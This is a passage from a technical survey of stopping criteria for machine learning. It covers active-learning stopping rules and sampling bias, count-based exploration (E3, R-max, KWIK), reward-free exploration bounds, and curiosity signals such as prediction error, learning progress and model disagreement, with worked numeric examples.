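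Because D depends on the direction of the comparison, the learner adds the values of r for both directions. It then divides this sum by the sum's value early in learning, and stops when this "error ratio" falls below a threshold.

The theorem doesn't require independent examples, so it holds however the learner chose them, which is an advantage in active learning. It avoids this requirement by comparing two posteriors with each other rather than with the truth. So if the posterior stops changing, D is zero whether the expected error is 1% or 40%.

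In experiments with four types of Bayesian model, the error ratio correlated with test error at above 0.9 in every case but one. In the exception, test error began to rise late in learning, which the criterion could not detect because it limits the size of a change but not its direction. With a Bayesian neural network, the ratio levelled off at about 0.2, so a learner with a threshold of 0.15 or 0.1 never stopped.

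### A learner that settles at twice the achievable error

Dasgupta describes a learner that never reaches the best available classifier, however many labels it buys. The examples lie on a line in four groups:

| Group, from left to right | Share of examples | True label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
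| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The learner can choose only one boundary, with negatives on the left and positives on the right. The best boundary lies between the first and second groups. It misclassifies only the left half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%.

The first random labels will probably come from the two large groups. Ten random labels include none from the second group 60% of the time. When that happens, the learner puts its boundary near the middle of the line, inside the third group, and requests the label of the nearest example. That example and every later one it selects are in the third group. The boundary settles between the two halves of that group, where it misclassifies the whole second group, an error of 5%.

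All three kinds of stopping rule can end learning at this point. The classifier assigns high confidence to its predictions for the second group because the group lies far from the boundary. It predicts the newest labels well because they all belong to examples near a boundary it has located. On a stop set of 2,000 examples, successive classifiers give the same wrong label to about 100 from the second group, and kappa reaches 1.

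In a pool of 10,000 examples, the third group has about 500. A learner that labelled all of these would have to move on to other groups and could discover its mistake. But it needs only about nine labels to locate the boundary among the 500. Its predictions then stop changing, so the stopping rule ends the labelling before the learner has to move on.

Realizability fails here because no single boundary fits all four groups. If one did, the learner would find it, because a positive second group would make the whole third group positive, and the answers to the learner's queries would move its boundary left. A richer model class wouldn't necessarily help. If the learner could also mark separate stretches of the line as positive, its class would contain the true labelling, but it could still settle on one boundary without ever asking about the second group.

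Dasgupta calls this sampling bias the most fundamental challenge in active learning. Because the learner chooses examples using its current model, they become less and less representative of the data as a whole. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) expect the problem to be worse when examples have many features, because there are more regions where a group could be missed. They also cite work by Schütze and colleagues on missed groups in text classification. For example, a filter for sports news might learn to separate football from politics and never request a label for an article on sailing.

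### Stopping when the remaining classifiers agree

Disagreement-based active learning avoids this failure by tracking every classifier that could still be right. Its simplest algorithm, CAL, keeps this set, the version space, as the learners of action models did. When a new example arrives, CAL requests its label only if the example falls in the disagreement region, the set of examples on which classifiers in the version space disagree.

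This gives a stopping rule with a guarantee. If realizability holds and the labels contain no errors, the true classifier is in the version space, so any other remaining classifier can differ from it only inside the disagreement region. If that region contains 1% of all examples, every remaining classifier has an error rate of at most 1%. The learner can estimate the region's share from unlabelled examples, without needing their labels.

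Suppose the examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner has seen a negative at 0.42 and a positive at 0.43. These two examples rule out every boundary outside the interval between them, and any boundary inside it has an error of at most 1%. Settled predictions don't guarantee such a limit, because the learner has compared the classifier only with the previous one, not with every other classifier that fits the examples.

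A weaker guarantee can hold without realizability. DHM, a later algorithm, keeps every classifier whose error so far is close to the lowest, with a tolerance large enough that the best classifier in the class is very probably kept. In the four-group example, every boundary between the two large groups is still a candidate after the first few labels. These candidates disagree about the second group, so DHM requests labels from it. If DHM stops when the disagreement region contains 1% of examples, its error is at most one percentage point above the best achievable, here 3.5%. This bound requires the unlabelled examples to be independent random draws from the population in which the classifier will be used.

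The guarantee requires more labels when even the best classifier makes mistakes. Dasgupta gives a lower bound on the number of labels proportional to ν²/ε², where ν is the best achievable error and ε is the permitted excess error. Reducing the permitted excess from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies this part of the label requirement by 100. The corresponding bound for labelling randomly chosen examples is proportional to ν/ε², which is 40 times as large when ν is 2.5%.

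Most version spaces are too large to list, so CAL can instead try to fit a classifier to all its data twice, once with each possible label for the new example, and request its label only if both fits succeed. But a large neural network can usually fit either label, so CAL would keep requesting labels. Ishibashi and Hino acknowledge that disagreement-based learning has a theoretically grounded stopping criterion but consider it difficult to apply to practical problems.

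Other methods correct the bias without a version space. Dasgupta and Hsu sort the unlabelled examples into a tree of clusters, then label random examples from each cluster and split any cluster whose labels are mixed. If m nearly pure clusters cover the data, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to m. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, weight the labelled examples to correct for how the learner selected them.

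### How often the rules stop too early

*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021), the first large comparison of stopping rules for active learning, reported favourable results for stabilizing predictions. The study tested 13 rules on nine datasets with three types of classifier, repeating each experiment 30 times. With support vector machines, stabilizing predictions was one of only six rules that stopped in every test, and it usually stopped near the point where accuracy levelled off. Its agreement score correlated with accuracy at 0.85, the highest of any rule's measure. With neural networks, however, it failed to stop on one dataset.

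A more recent experiment shows how a stability rule can fail even when the learner picks its examples at random. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, had learners work out a hidden yes-or-no rule about strings of 8, 12 or 16 bits. In one condition, 90% of the strings came from a restricted set and 10% from the full range. The stability rule stopped the learner once its predictions on 128 unlabelled strings had stayed the same at two checks in a row.

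This rule stopped with an error above 2% in 193 of 600 trials. In those trials the learner was typically right about the restricted set and wrong about half of the other strings, for a total error of about 5%. With 12 bits, the two checks cover 12 new labels, and there is about a 39% chance that all 12 strings lie in the restricted set. When only 1% of the strings came from the full range, the same mistake added just 0.5% to the error, and the rule exceeded the 2% limit in four trials. A stability rule is therefore most dangerous when the checks can easily miss a group of inputs that is still common enough for mistakes on it to push the total error over the limit.

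Lu also tested a rule that stopped only after the classifier had labelled 252 fresh random strings without a mistake. The classifier's error was never above 2% when this rule stopped. But the rule used an average of 1,033 labels, compared with 27 for the stability rule, and in 12% of trials it did not stop within the limit. Lu's stability rule is simplified and does not reproduce any published method, so its failure rate does not apply directly to stabilizing predictions.

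Recent evidence from real projects comes mostly from a related task, screening articles for systematic reviews. A program ranks the unread abstracts by predicted relevance, and the reviewers decide when to stop reading. They aim to find all the relevant articles, whereas active learning aims to train a good classifier. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of articles. Almost all either stopped too early or missed much of the possible saving in reading. Only one, a statistical test of whether the reviewers had found enough of the relevant articles, reliably met its target, and it tended to stop late.

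Repke and colleagues found that reviewers often go through a stretch with no new relevant articles and then start finding them again. Most methods wrongly stop during such a stretch. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model gets stuck for a while, which would make it similar to Dasgupta's learner.

A common rule is to stop screening after a set number of irrelevant articles in a row. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five reviews to find how large that number must be to avoid missing any relevant article. It averaged 2% of all the articles in one review and 31% in another, and the highest figure in any simulation was 61%, so no single number was sure to miss nothing and still save much work. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded articles automatically, and 57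 of them did not state a stopping criterion, so readers can't check how the reviewers decided to stop.

### Saving labels rather than certifying accuracy

Defenders of stability rules can reply that the rules were not meant to guarantee accuracy, so these failures don't count against them. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker wanted to avoid paying for labels that no longer improve the classifier, and they let users adjust the threshold because users value accuracy differently. A rule that saves 90% of the labels may be well worth a one-point loss of accuracy.

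*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes training a program to analyse the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The program labelled each batch of text, and an annotator corrected the labels. The share of words that needed correction levelled off at about the same time as accuracy on a separate test set. The paper recommends using this share as a stopping signal in projects that lack the resources to create a test set. It is a stronger signal than agreement between two classifiers, because a person has checked the predictions.

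Pullar-Strecker and colleagues turn the bargain into a calculation. The total cost is the number of labels times the price of a label, plus the expected number of mistakes times the cost of a mistake. They give two examples:

| | Reading mammograms | Choosing whom to send advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a label | $13.60 | $1 |
| Cost of a mistake | $10,742 | $20 |
| Predictions over the classifier's life | 336,000 | 2,000 |
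| Value of one percentage point of accuracy | About $36 million | $400 |

Rules that stop late did best for mammograms, where one point of accuracy is worth more than two million labels. Stability rules were preferable for advertising, where a point is worth 400 labels. Work on document screening has also begun to tie stopping to how the results will be used. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision it will inform, even if some relevant articles remain unread. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the decision-maker's costs and attitude to risk.

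The reply is sound but limited, because a stability rule can misjudge even the value of more labels. The rule measures how much the latest labels changed the classifier, but labels the learner chose in a different way could change it more. In the four-group example, another label near the boundary would not improve the classifier, while 59 random labels would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the overlooked group.

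The same costs determine whether random labels are worth buying. A learner needs 598 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one example from a group that makes up 0.5% of examples. In the mammogram example, those labels would cost about $8,100, and misclassifying such a group would cost about $18 million. In the advertising example, they would cost $598 to prevent a loss of $200.

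## Stopping after enough visits to every state

Unlike a learner that can request a label for any example in its pool, an agent in an environment has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and each action affects where it can go next. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model and plans with it, deals with this by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. The agent treats an action in a given state as "known" after enough tries, and it can stop exploring when all the actions that matter to its plans are known in the relevant states.

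### From frequencies to a number of visits

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions, in which the agent always sees its current state. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The Markov property means that this probability depends only on s and a, not on anything that happened earlier.

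The agent's empirical transition model estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency. If the agent has tried a door 200 times from the same state and the door opened 190 times, the estimate is 0.95.

An agent's trajectory is not a series of independent trials, but the Markov property makes the visits to any one state-action pair behave like one. Each visit draws the next state afresh, with the same probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the frequency after m visits misses the true probability by more than ε:

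P(|estimate − truth| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

This is at most δ′ as long as

m ≥ ln(2/δ′) / (2ε²).

Suppose there are 50 states and two actions, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Each action either works or leaves the agent where it is, so each pair has one unknown probability. All 100 estimates must be within 0.05 of the truth, with at most a 1% chance that any of them is not. Splitting that 1% equally allows each pair a 0.01% chance of failure, so m is ln(20,000)/0.005, or about 1,981 visits per pair.

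The required number of visits rises much faster with precision than with confidence. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 raises it to 7,923, while cutting the failure probability by a factor of 100 raises it only to 2,902.

### E3 and R-max

The agent can't determine from a count alone how to reach the state-action pairs it has tried too rarely, or whether they are worth reaching. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) solves this with the E3 algorithm ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"). In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. The state becomes known when the agent has tried every action in it m times.

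In a known state, E3 plans T steps ahead with a model that contains only the known states. It merges all the others into one extra state that the agent can't leave. It then computes two plans:

1. The first plan earns as much reward as possible, counting the extra state as worth nothing. If this comes close enough to the best achievable reward, the agent follows the plan. In the version for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, E3 halts and returns it.
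2. Otherwise the agent follows the second plan, which has the best chance of reaching the extra state, and so of reaching something unknown.

One of the two plans always works. If the best policy earns much more than the first plan, some of its reward must come from outside the known states, so the agent must have a reasonable chance of leaving them. The test in the first step uses the best achievable reward, which an agent would not normally know, but Kearns and Singh later remove the need to know it.

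*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. In the agent's model, every unknown state-action pair leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model. Once it has visited a pair m times, it replaces that pair's fictitious transition with the observed frequencies.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plans ten steps ahead. It can get 0.6 per step where it is, or walk three unrewarded steps to a door it has never tried. In its model, each of the remaining seven steps gives a reward of 1, which averages 0.7 over all ten, so it goes to the door. If the walk took five steps, the average would be 0.5 and the agent would stay. Staying would then be the right choice over ten steps whatever is behind the door, because the real rewards can't exceed the fictitious ones in the model.

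An R-max agent can therefore stop exploring while its model still predicts the maximum reward for an action it has never tried. That prediction is probably false, but the agent has marked that part of the model as unknown. Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem is about reward, not the accuracy of the whole model. They expect that an agent in an MDP will at some point be able to recognize that its model is good enough, either because every state-action pair is known or because the agent can show that it is too unlikely to reach the unknown ones for them to matter.

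### From small model errors to small value errors

Both algorithms rely on the simulation lemma, which links errors in a model's probabilities to errors in the value of a plan. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's version, rewards lie between 0 and R, and every transition probability in the model is within

ε / (S · T · R)

of the true one. Then, for every policy and every starting state, the model's prediction of the average reward over T steps is within ε of the truth.

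The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time. If each probability is off by at most α, using the model for one more step changes the probabilities of all possible paths by at most Sα in total. After T replacements the paths come entirely from the model, and the total change is at most STα. The average reward on any path is at most R, so the predicted value changes by at most STαR.

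Small errors can add up quickly. If a robot has to pass through ten doors in a row and each opens 95% of the time, it gets through all ten 60% of the time. A model that estimates 90% for each door predicts 35%.

The 1,981 visits therefore guarantee very little about plans. In that example only two states can follow each pair, so S is 2 in the formula. With T = 10 and R = 1, an error of 0.05 per probability gives a bound of 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, which is the whole range of possible values. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 198,000 visits per pair, or about 173 million if any of the 50 states could follow. The formula for m in the R-max algorithm is looser and gives 8 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do well with a far smaller m, but the proof no longer applies to it.

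With enough visits, the guarantee covers every policy that stays among the known pairs for T steps, including policies the agent has never followed, so it is stronger than on-policy accuracy. It does not cover longer plans, or states the agent can't return to. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a starting state in which every action but one leads somewhere much worse. A learner without prior knowledge can find the right action only by trying the others too, so it has to be able to return to the starting state. They consider their results mainly interesting for environments where the agent can reach any state from any other.

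### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

Counting treats every state-action pair separately, so an agent that has opened 1,000 identical doors learns nothing about the next one. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) extends the idea of "known" to learners that generalize. In its framework, KWIK, the learner receives one input at a time and must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". It observes the outcome only when it answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must be limited.

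The KWIK guarantee holds for inputs in any order, even one an adversary chooses. It therefore still holds when an agent's own decisions change the inputs it meets, unlike Angluin's guarantee for random samples. An agent like R-max can use any KWIK learner as its model by treating each "I don't know" as the maximum reward.

How many such answers a learner needs depends on the model class:

| What the learner has to learn | "I don't know" answers needed |
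|---|---|
| Any function of finitely many inputs, without noise | At most one per input |
| One of finitely many hypotheses, without noise | At most the number of hypotheses minus one |
| A coin's probability of heads | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), as in Hoeffding's inequality |
| A linear function of d quantities, without noise | At most d |
| The same function with noise | Roughly d³/ε⁴ |
| Which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold | Possibly as many as about 2^(n/2) |

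The learner in the second row keeps a version space, as CAL does, and answers "I don't know" where CAL would request a label. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner answers "I don't know" at most 379 times. If it instead memorized the result for every possible group of patrons, it could give that answer more than a million times.

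The last row shows the effect of forbidding guesses. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most n + 1 times. With n = 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" about a million times.

Another example shows why an agent should keep track of what it doesn't know. The cost of each road in a network is a weighted sum of three visible features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. After taking the middle of three routes, it has observed that roads with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can deduce by subtraction that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but not what a road with features (0, 0, 1) costs, and the top route includes such a road. A learner that only fits weights to the data might choose weights of (1, 1, 1), which match every observation.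 It would then estimate the cost of the top route as 14, when the real cost is 12, and keep taking the middle route, which costs 13.

KWIK assumes realizability, meaning that the true function is in the learner's hypothesis class. If it isn't, the number of "I don't know" answers is still limited, but the learner's other predictions are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The learner then stops answering "I don't know" and makes wrong predictions, like the agent that considered lamp counts only up to 8. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call the assumption a major limitation and study a version of KWIK without it.

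### Stopping when no plan could be far wrong

An agent may have to explore before anyone has decided what it should do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that will later have to perform dozens of tasks, and of a regulator who tests a system against several safety criteria after the data are collected. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues formalized this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent first explores without rewards, in episodes of H steps. It then receives any reward function with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must find a policy within ε of the best one without collecting more data.

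Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, give this problem an internal convergence criterion. For every state, action and step h, their algorithm RF-UCRL computes a bound on how badly the model could misjudge the value of any policy under any reward function. Without discounting, the bound is

E_h(s, a) = (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b),

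or H − h if that is smaller. Here n is the number of times the agent has taken a in s at step h, P̂ is the empirical model, and β is a term that grows slowly with n. The first part is the possible error in this transition, multiplied by the reward still at stake. The second is the possible error further on, weighted by the chance of getting there. The calculation starts from the end of the episode, where the bound is zero, and works backwards.

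The agent always takes the action with the largest bound and stops when the largest bound in the starting state is at most ε/2. The value of the model's best policy is then within ε of the value of the truly best policy, because the model's estimate is at most ε/2 too high for the first policy and at most ε/2 too low for the second.

Even a tiny problem takes many episodes. With ten states, two actions, two steps per episode, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the rule needs about 80,000 tries of each action in the starting state.

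Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. The agent started in the middle, had 20 steps per episode, and moved in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Random actions never took it to the ends. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and its value estimates were nearly as good as those of an agent that could sample any state directly. A second algorithm, which observed a reward at the right-hand end, explored mostly that side and met its own stopping rule much sooner.

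### How many episodes this takes

For small ε, RF-UCRL needs on the order of S²AH⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 matches this lower bound, so the number of episodes needed for MDPs with finitely many states is now known up to logarithmic factors.

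One factor of S comes from the number of states the agent has to visit, and the other comes from the rewards it doesn't yet know. The proof uses states that lead almost evenly to many others. A later reward function can favour any subset of those others, so the agent must learn the whole distribution. Ridel and Cohen also let the agent wait before it moves on, and they change the probabilities at every step, which multiplies the work by H.

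R-max can also explore without rewards if it sets the reward of every known state to zero, leaving only an intrinsic reward for novelty. According to the available analysis, it then needs on the order of H¹¹S²A/ε³ episodes, which is a billion times the optimal number when H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

If the agent knows the possible reward functions in advance, one factor of S disappears from the number of episodes needed. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes are enough for M known reward functions. Earlier algorithms, which explored without seeing the rewards, needed extra episodes that made up most of the total unless ε was very small. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, an algorithm from 2024 reached the optimal rate only for ε below about one in eight million. Ridel and Cohen raised this limit to about one in a hundred,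 and Chen and Zhang's algorithm has no such restriction. But it fixes the number of episodes in advance, so the agent doesn't use its own data to decide when to stop.

### States that are hard to reach

No agent can visit a state thousands of times if even the best policy reaches it only once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and each can affect the total reward by at most H when reached, so ignoring them changes a policy's value by at most ε/2. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1 in 20,000. RF-UCRL needs no explicit threshold because its formula gives little weight to states that the agent seldom reaches.

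The final model may be completely wrong about such states. Jin and colleagues say that their model cannot be nearly correct for every transition, and prove only that it gives a nearly correct value for every policy, measured from the start of an episode.

Ignoring these states is reasonable if no step can gain or lose more than 1. But suppose the robot destroys itself in one of them, and its owner counts this as a loss of 10,000. A 1 in 20,000 chance of this happening is then an expected loss of 0.5, five times the permitted error. To cover such losses, the owner has to divide all rewards and ε by 10,000, which multiplies the number of episodes by 100 million. The regulator who wants to choose safety criteria after exploration would still have to decide beforehand how large the worst loss could be.

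### When the observation is not the full state

All these guarantees require the agent to see the full state. Kearns and Singh warn that this may be impractical, and Brafman and Tennenholtz list it as one of their two central assumptions.

The lamp machine violates it. Suppose k = 3, and the lamp always goes dark again before the agent's next choice. An agent that treats what it sees at that moment as the full state has a model with only one state. It tries to learn one number, the probability that a press makes the lamp flash.

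If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press, the lamp flashes once every 14 steps on average, and seven of those steps are presses, so the estimate approaches 1/7. By the earlier calculation, the agent's confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.19 after 1,981 presses, and from 0.138 to 0.148 after 198,100. If the agent then presses constantly, the lamp flashes on every third press.

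| Behaviour | Flashes per press |
|---|---|
| Waits after every second press | 0 |
| Presses half the time, at random | 1/7, or 14% |
| Presses 90% of the time, at random | 30% |
| Always presses | 1/3, or 33% |

Although each rate is correct for the behaviour that produced it, none is a property of the machine. The true probability is 0 when the count is 0 or 1, and 1 when the count is 2. The agent's estimate is an average of these probabilities, weighted by its own behaviour, and more presses only make the agent more certain of that average.

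E3 does even worse on this lamp. Balanced wandering picks the action that the agent has tried less often and breaks ties at random, so each pair of steps (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) contains one press and one wait. The agent therefore never presses more than twice in a row, and the lamp never flashes. However large m is, E3 marks the state as known with an estimated flash probability of zero.

The agent that tosses a coin could discover the problem by counting flashes separately for presses right after a wait and presses right after another press. The first kind never produces a flash, while the second does 2/7 of the time. In an MDP with one state, the two rates would be the same. But the agent has to know which part of its history to check, and a machine with a larger k may depend on events much further back.

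### When the environment changes after the count is complete

The guarantees also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same between visits. In the theory of reward-free exploration, the probabilities can differ between the steps of an episode, but each step must have the same probabilities in every episode.

R-max computes a pair's probabilities when the pair becomes known and does not revise them. If a door opens on 95% of the first 2,000 tries, and then its hinge jams and it opens only 20% of the time, the agent keeps planning as if it opens 95% of the time.

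An agent that kept averaging all its tries would also adapt slowly. After 2,000 more tries, its estimate would be 57.5%, with a confidence interval of about 3.5 points on either side, though the door has never opened at that rate. The estimate would take 28,000 tries after the change to fall to 25%.

Comparing recent results with the model's prediction works much faster. If the door still opened 95% of the time, five or more failures in ten tries would happen only about once in 16,000 sets of ten. With the jammed hinge, ten tries would produce eight failures on average. After five or more failures, the agent could mark the pair as unknown again and start a new count.

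Like any such check, this works only for pairs the agent still visits. To notice changes elsewhere, the agent has to let old counts expire and revisit those pairs. It can't determine from its data how often to do so without some assumption about how fast the environment changes.

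## Stopping when curiosity signals fall to zero

Counting visits is of little use to an agent that sees through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Researchers often give such agents an intrinsic reward instead, which is a number that the agent computes for itself and tries to maximise. The reward is meant to be high where the agent's model can still improve. Researchers designed most of these "curiosity" signals to direct exploration, but an agent that explores only for this reward has no reason to continue once the reward falls to zero, so the signal also works as an internal convergence criterion.

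### Three signals and what zero means

Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, its model f predicts the observation f(s, a), and the agent then observes s′. The three main signals are:

- Prediction error, the distance between the prediction and the observation: ‖f(s, a) − s′‖.
- Learning progress, the recent fall in that error: ‖f_old(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_new(s, a) − s′‖, where f_new is the model after further training.
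- Disagreement, the variance among the predictions of K models: (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖², where f̄ is their average.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the first two signals to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The third, disagreement, comes from *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019), which used five networks with different random starting weights and trained each on a different random resample of the data. Disagreement is the only one of the three that the agent can compute before it acts, because its formula doesn't contain the next state, s′.

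The table shows where each signal ends up after long training.

| Situation | Prediction error | Learning progress | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has mastered it | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| It is pure noise | Above zero | Zero | Zero |
| It has a pattern that the model can't represent | Above zero | Zero | Zero |
| The agent has never tried it | Not measured | Not measured | Depends on how the models extrapolate |

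Zero prediction error is the strongest of these results, but it covers only what the agent has tried.

### Noise never becomes predictable

The noisy-TV problem is the standard example of how prediction error can fail as a curiosity signal. An agent watching television static can't predict the next frame, so its error stays high and it keeps watching.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the agent with surprisal, a version of prediction error for models that output probabilities. Surprisal is −log P(s′ | s, a), where P is the probability the model gave to what happened. Its average is the sum of two terms, the randomness of the environment and the gap between the model and the truth. For a fair coin, the first term is one bit per toss even when the model is perfect. Only the second term measures the model's error, but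 the agent can't subtract the first without already knowing the true probabilities. Achiam and Sastry argued that this may do little harm if the agent finds its task's reward before its model is fully trained, but that doesn't help an agent that has to determine when its model is finished.

Bhaskara and Wang tested several signals in a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid, every cell always shows the same pattern. In the other half, the pattern is random on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's average error on the learnable half:

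| Reward for exploring | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Learning progress after one training step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that outputs 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on both halves. The agent that followed prediction error had therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half, because it spent nearly all its time among the random patterns.

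A threshold above zero wouldn't solve the problem. With a threshold below 7.07, the agent could never finish in the random half. With a higher one, it could finish in the learnable half with a model that outputs 0.5 everywhere.

The best method in the table uses a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate how much error will remain on each transition after the model has trained on it. The agent's reward is the current error minus this estimate. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model was accurate, because a cell's unpredictability is easier to learn than its pattern. An agent that knew the true noise level did only slightly better, with a final error of 1.74. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested the critic only in this grid.

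### Robots that revise a rule when it fails

Wei-Min Shen and colleagues at the University of Southern California built an early agent that learned from prediction failures without using them as a reward. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Surprise-Based Learning (SBL)* describes the agent's model as a set of rules, each linking what the robot observes before an action to what it should observe afterwards. A surprise is a mismatch between the prediction and the outcome.

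Suppose one rule is "if a red wall is visible and the robot drives forward, the wall will look bigger". The rule works until the robot is up against the wall, where driving forward changes nothing. The robot compares this failure with the rule's last success and finds a difference, such as the floor being visible then but not now. It then splits the rule in two, one for when the floor is visible and one for when it isn't.

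Correct predictions don't change the rules, so the rules can stop changing while still incomplete. In early trials in a box with four coloured walls, the robot sometimes had no more surprises but still couldn't plan a route to the view it was supposed to find. The rules it formed depended on how far it turned at a time, and it could end up without a rule linking one wall to the next.

A faulty sensor reading also looks like a surprise. *A robust cognitive architecture for learning from surprises* (Collins and Shen, 2017) handles this by replacing fixed forecasts with probabilities that depend on a sequence of recent actions and observations. On the lamp with k = 3, for example, a press always produces a flash if it follows "wait, press, press" and never if it follows "wait, press". The agent lengthens these sequences as needed, with no preset limit. Collins and Shen proved that their algorithm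 converges and showed in small environments that it could learn an accurate model from one continuous run.

### Mastered, or too hard to learn

Learning progress solves the noisy-TV problem because a model stops improving on static. But a model also stops improving on a pattern it can't represent. For example, an agent that presses at random and uses a one-state model of the lamp with k = 3 settles on an estimate of one flash in seven presses. Its learning progress is then zero, although the lamp isn't random.

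Disagreement between models fails in the same way. If the agent trained five one-state models on resamples of 10,000 presses, their estimates would typically differ by less than a percentage point. Prediction error would stay above zero, but it would also do so if the lamp really flashed at random one time in seven.

Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, which obey ordinary physics but whose final positions are extremely difficult to predict. Their signal is designed to make the agent lose interest in such things, and it does so because the networks all come to predict the same average outcome. This is sensible for exploration, since the agent has better uses for its time. But if the agent stops learning when the signal falls to zero, it can't tell whether it has learned to predict the keys or failed to.

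The critic has the same limitation. Bhaskara and Wang point out that, for a model of limited size, the critic's estimate includes any error the model can't remove. A reward of zero then means the model is about as accurate as it can become.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, base a curiosity reward on comparing the logarithm of the current model's error with the value expected from the previous model, which a second network estimates. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which measures how far new data shift the agent's beliefs about its model. Zero reward therefore implies zero information gain. But repeating a harmless experiment also gives zero information gain, whether or not the agent's beliefs are true.

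In one of their experiments, the reward reached zero after about 150 steps in both conditions, although the model could predict the next image in only one of them. In that condition, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image. In the other, a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9.

The method made exploration more robust to noise. In a simulated car on a hill, it covered 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed. Adding an action that produced random observations reduced coverage to 67%. With the same change, coverage fell from 91% to 61% for a method that explored where an ensemble of models disagreed.

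A low reward can also be temporary. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are very rare, Hou and colleagues' agent received less and less reward as its exploration slowed. After about 20 million steps, it entered a part of the game it had never seen, and the reward rose sharply. If the agent had treated the earlier decline as a sign that its model was complete, it would have missed this part. In Achiam and Sastry's older experiments with a similar car, the model converged so early that the learning-progress reward was exactly zero, and the agent did poorly at the task.

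### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models is the only signal that provides information about actions the agent hasn't tried, but that information depends on how the models extrapolate. Suppose a cart pushed off at v metres per second rolls v² metres before it stops. An agent has tested speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and it trains five straight-line models, each on four of the five results.

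| Speed left out of training | Predicted distance at speed 3 | Predicted distance at speed 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 129 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 111 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 114 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 116 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 95 |
| True distance | 9 | 400 |

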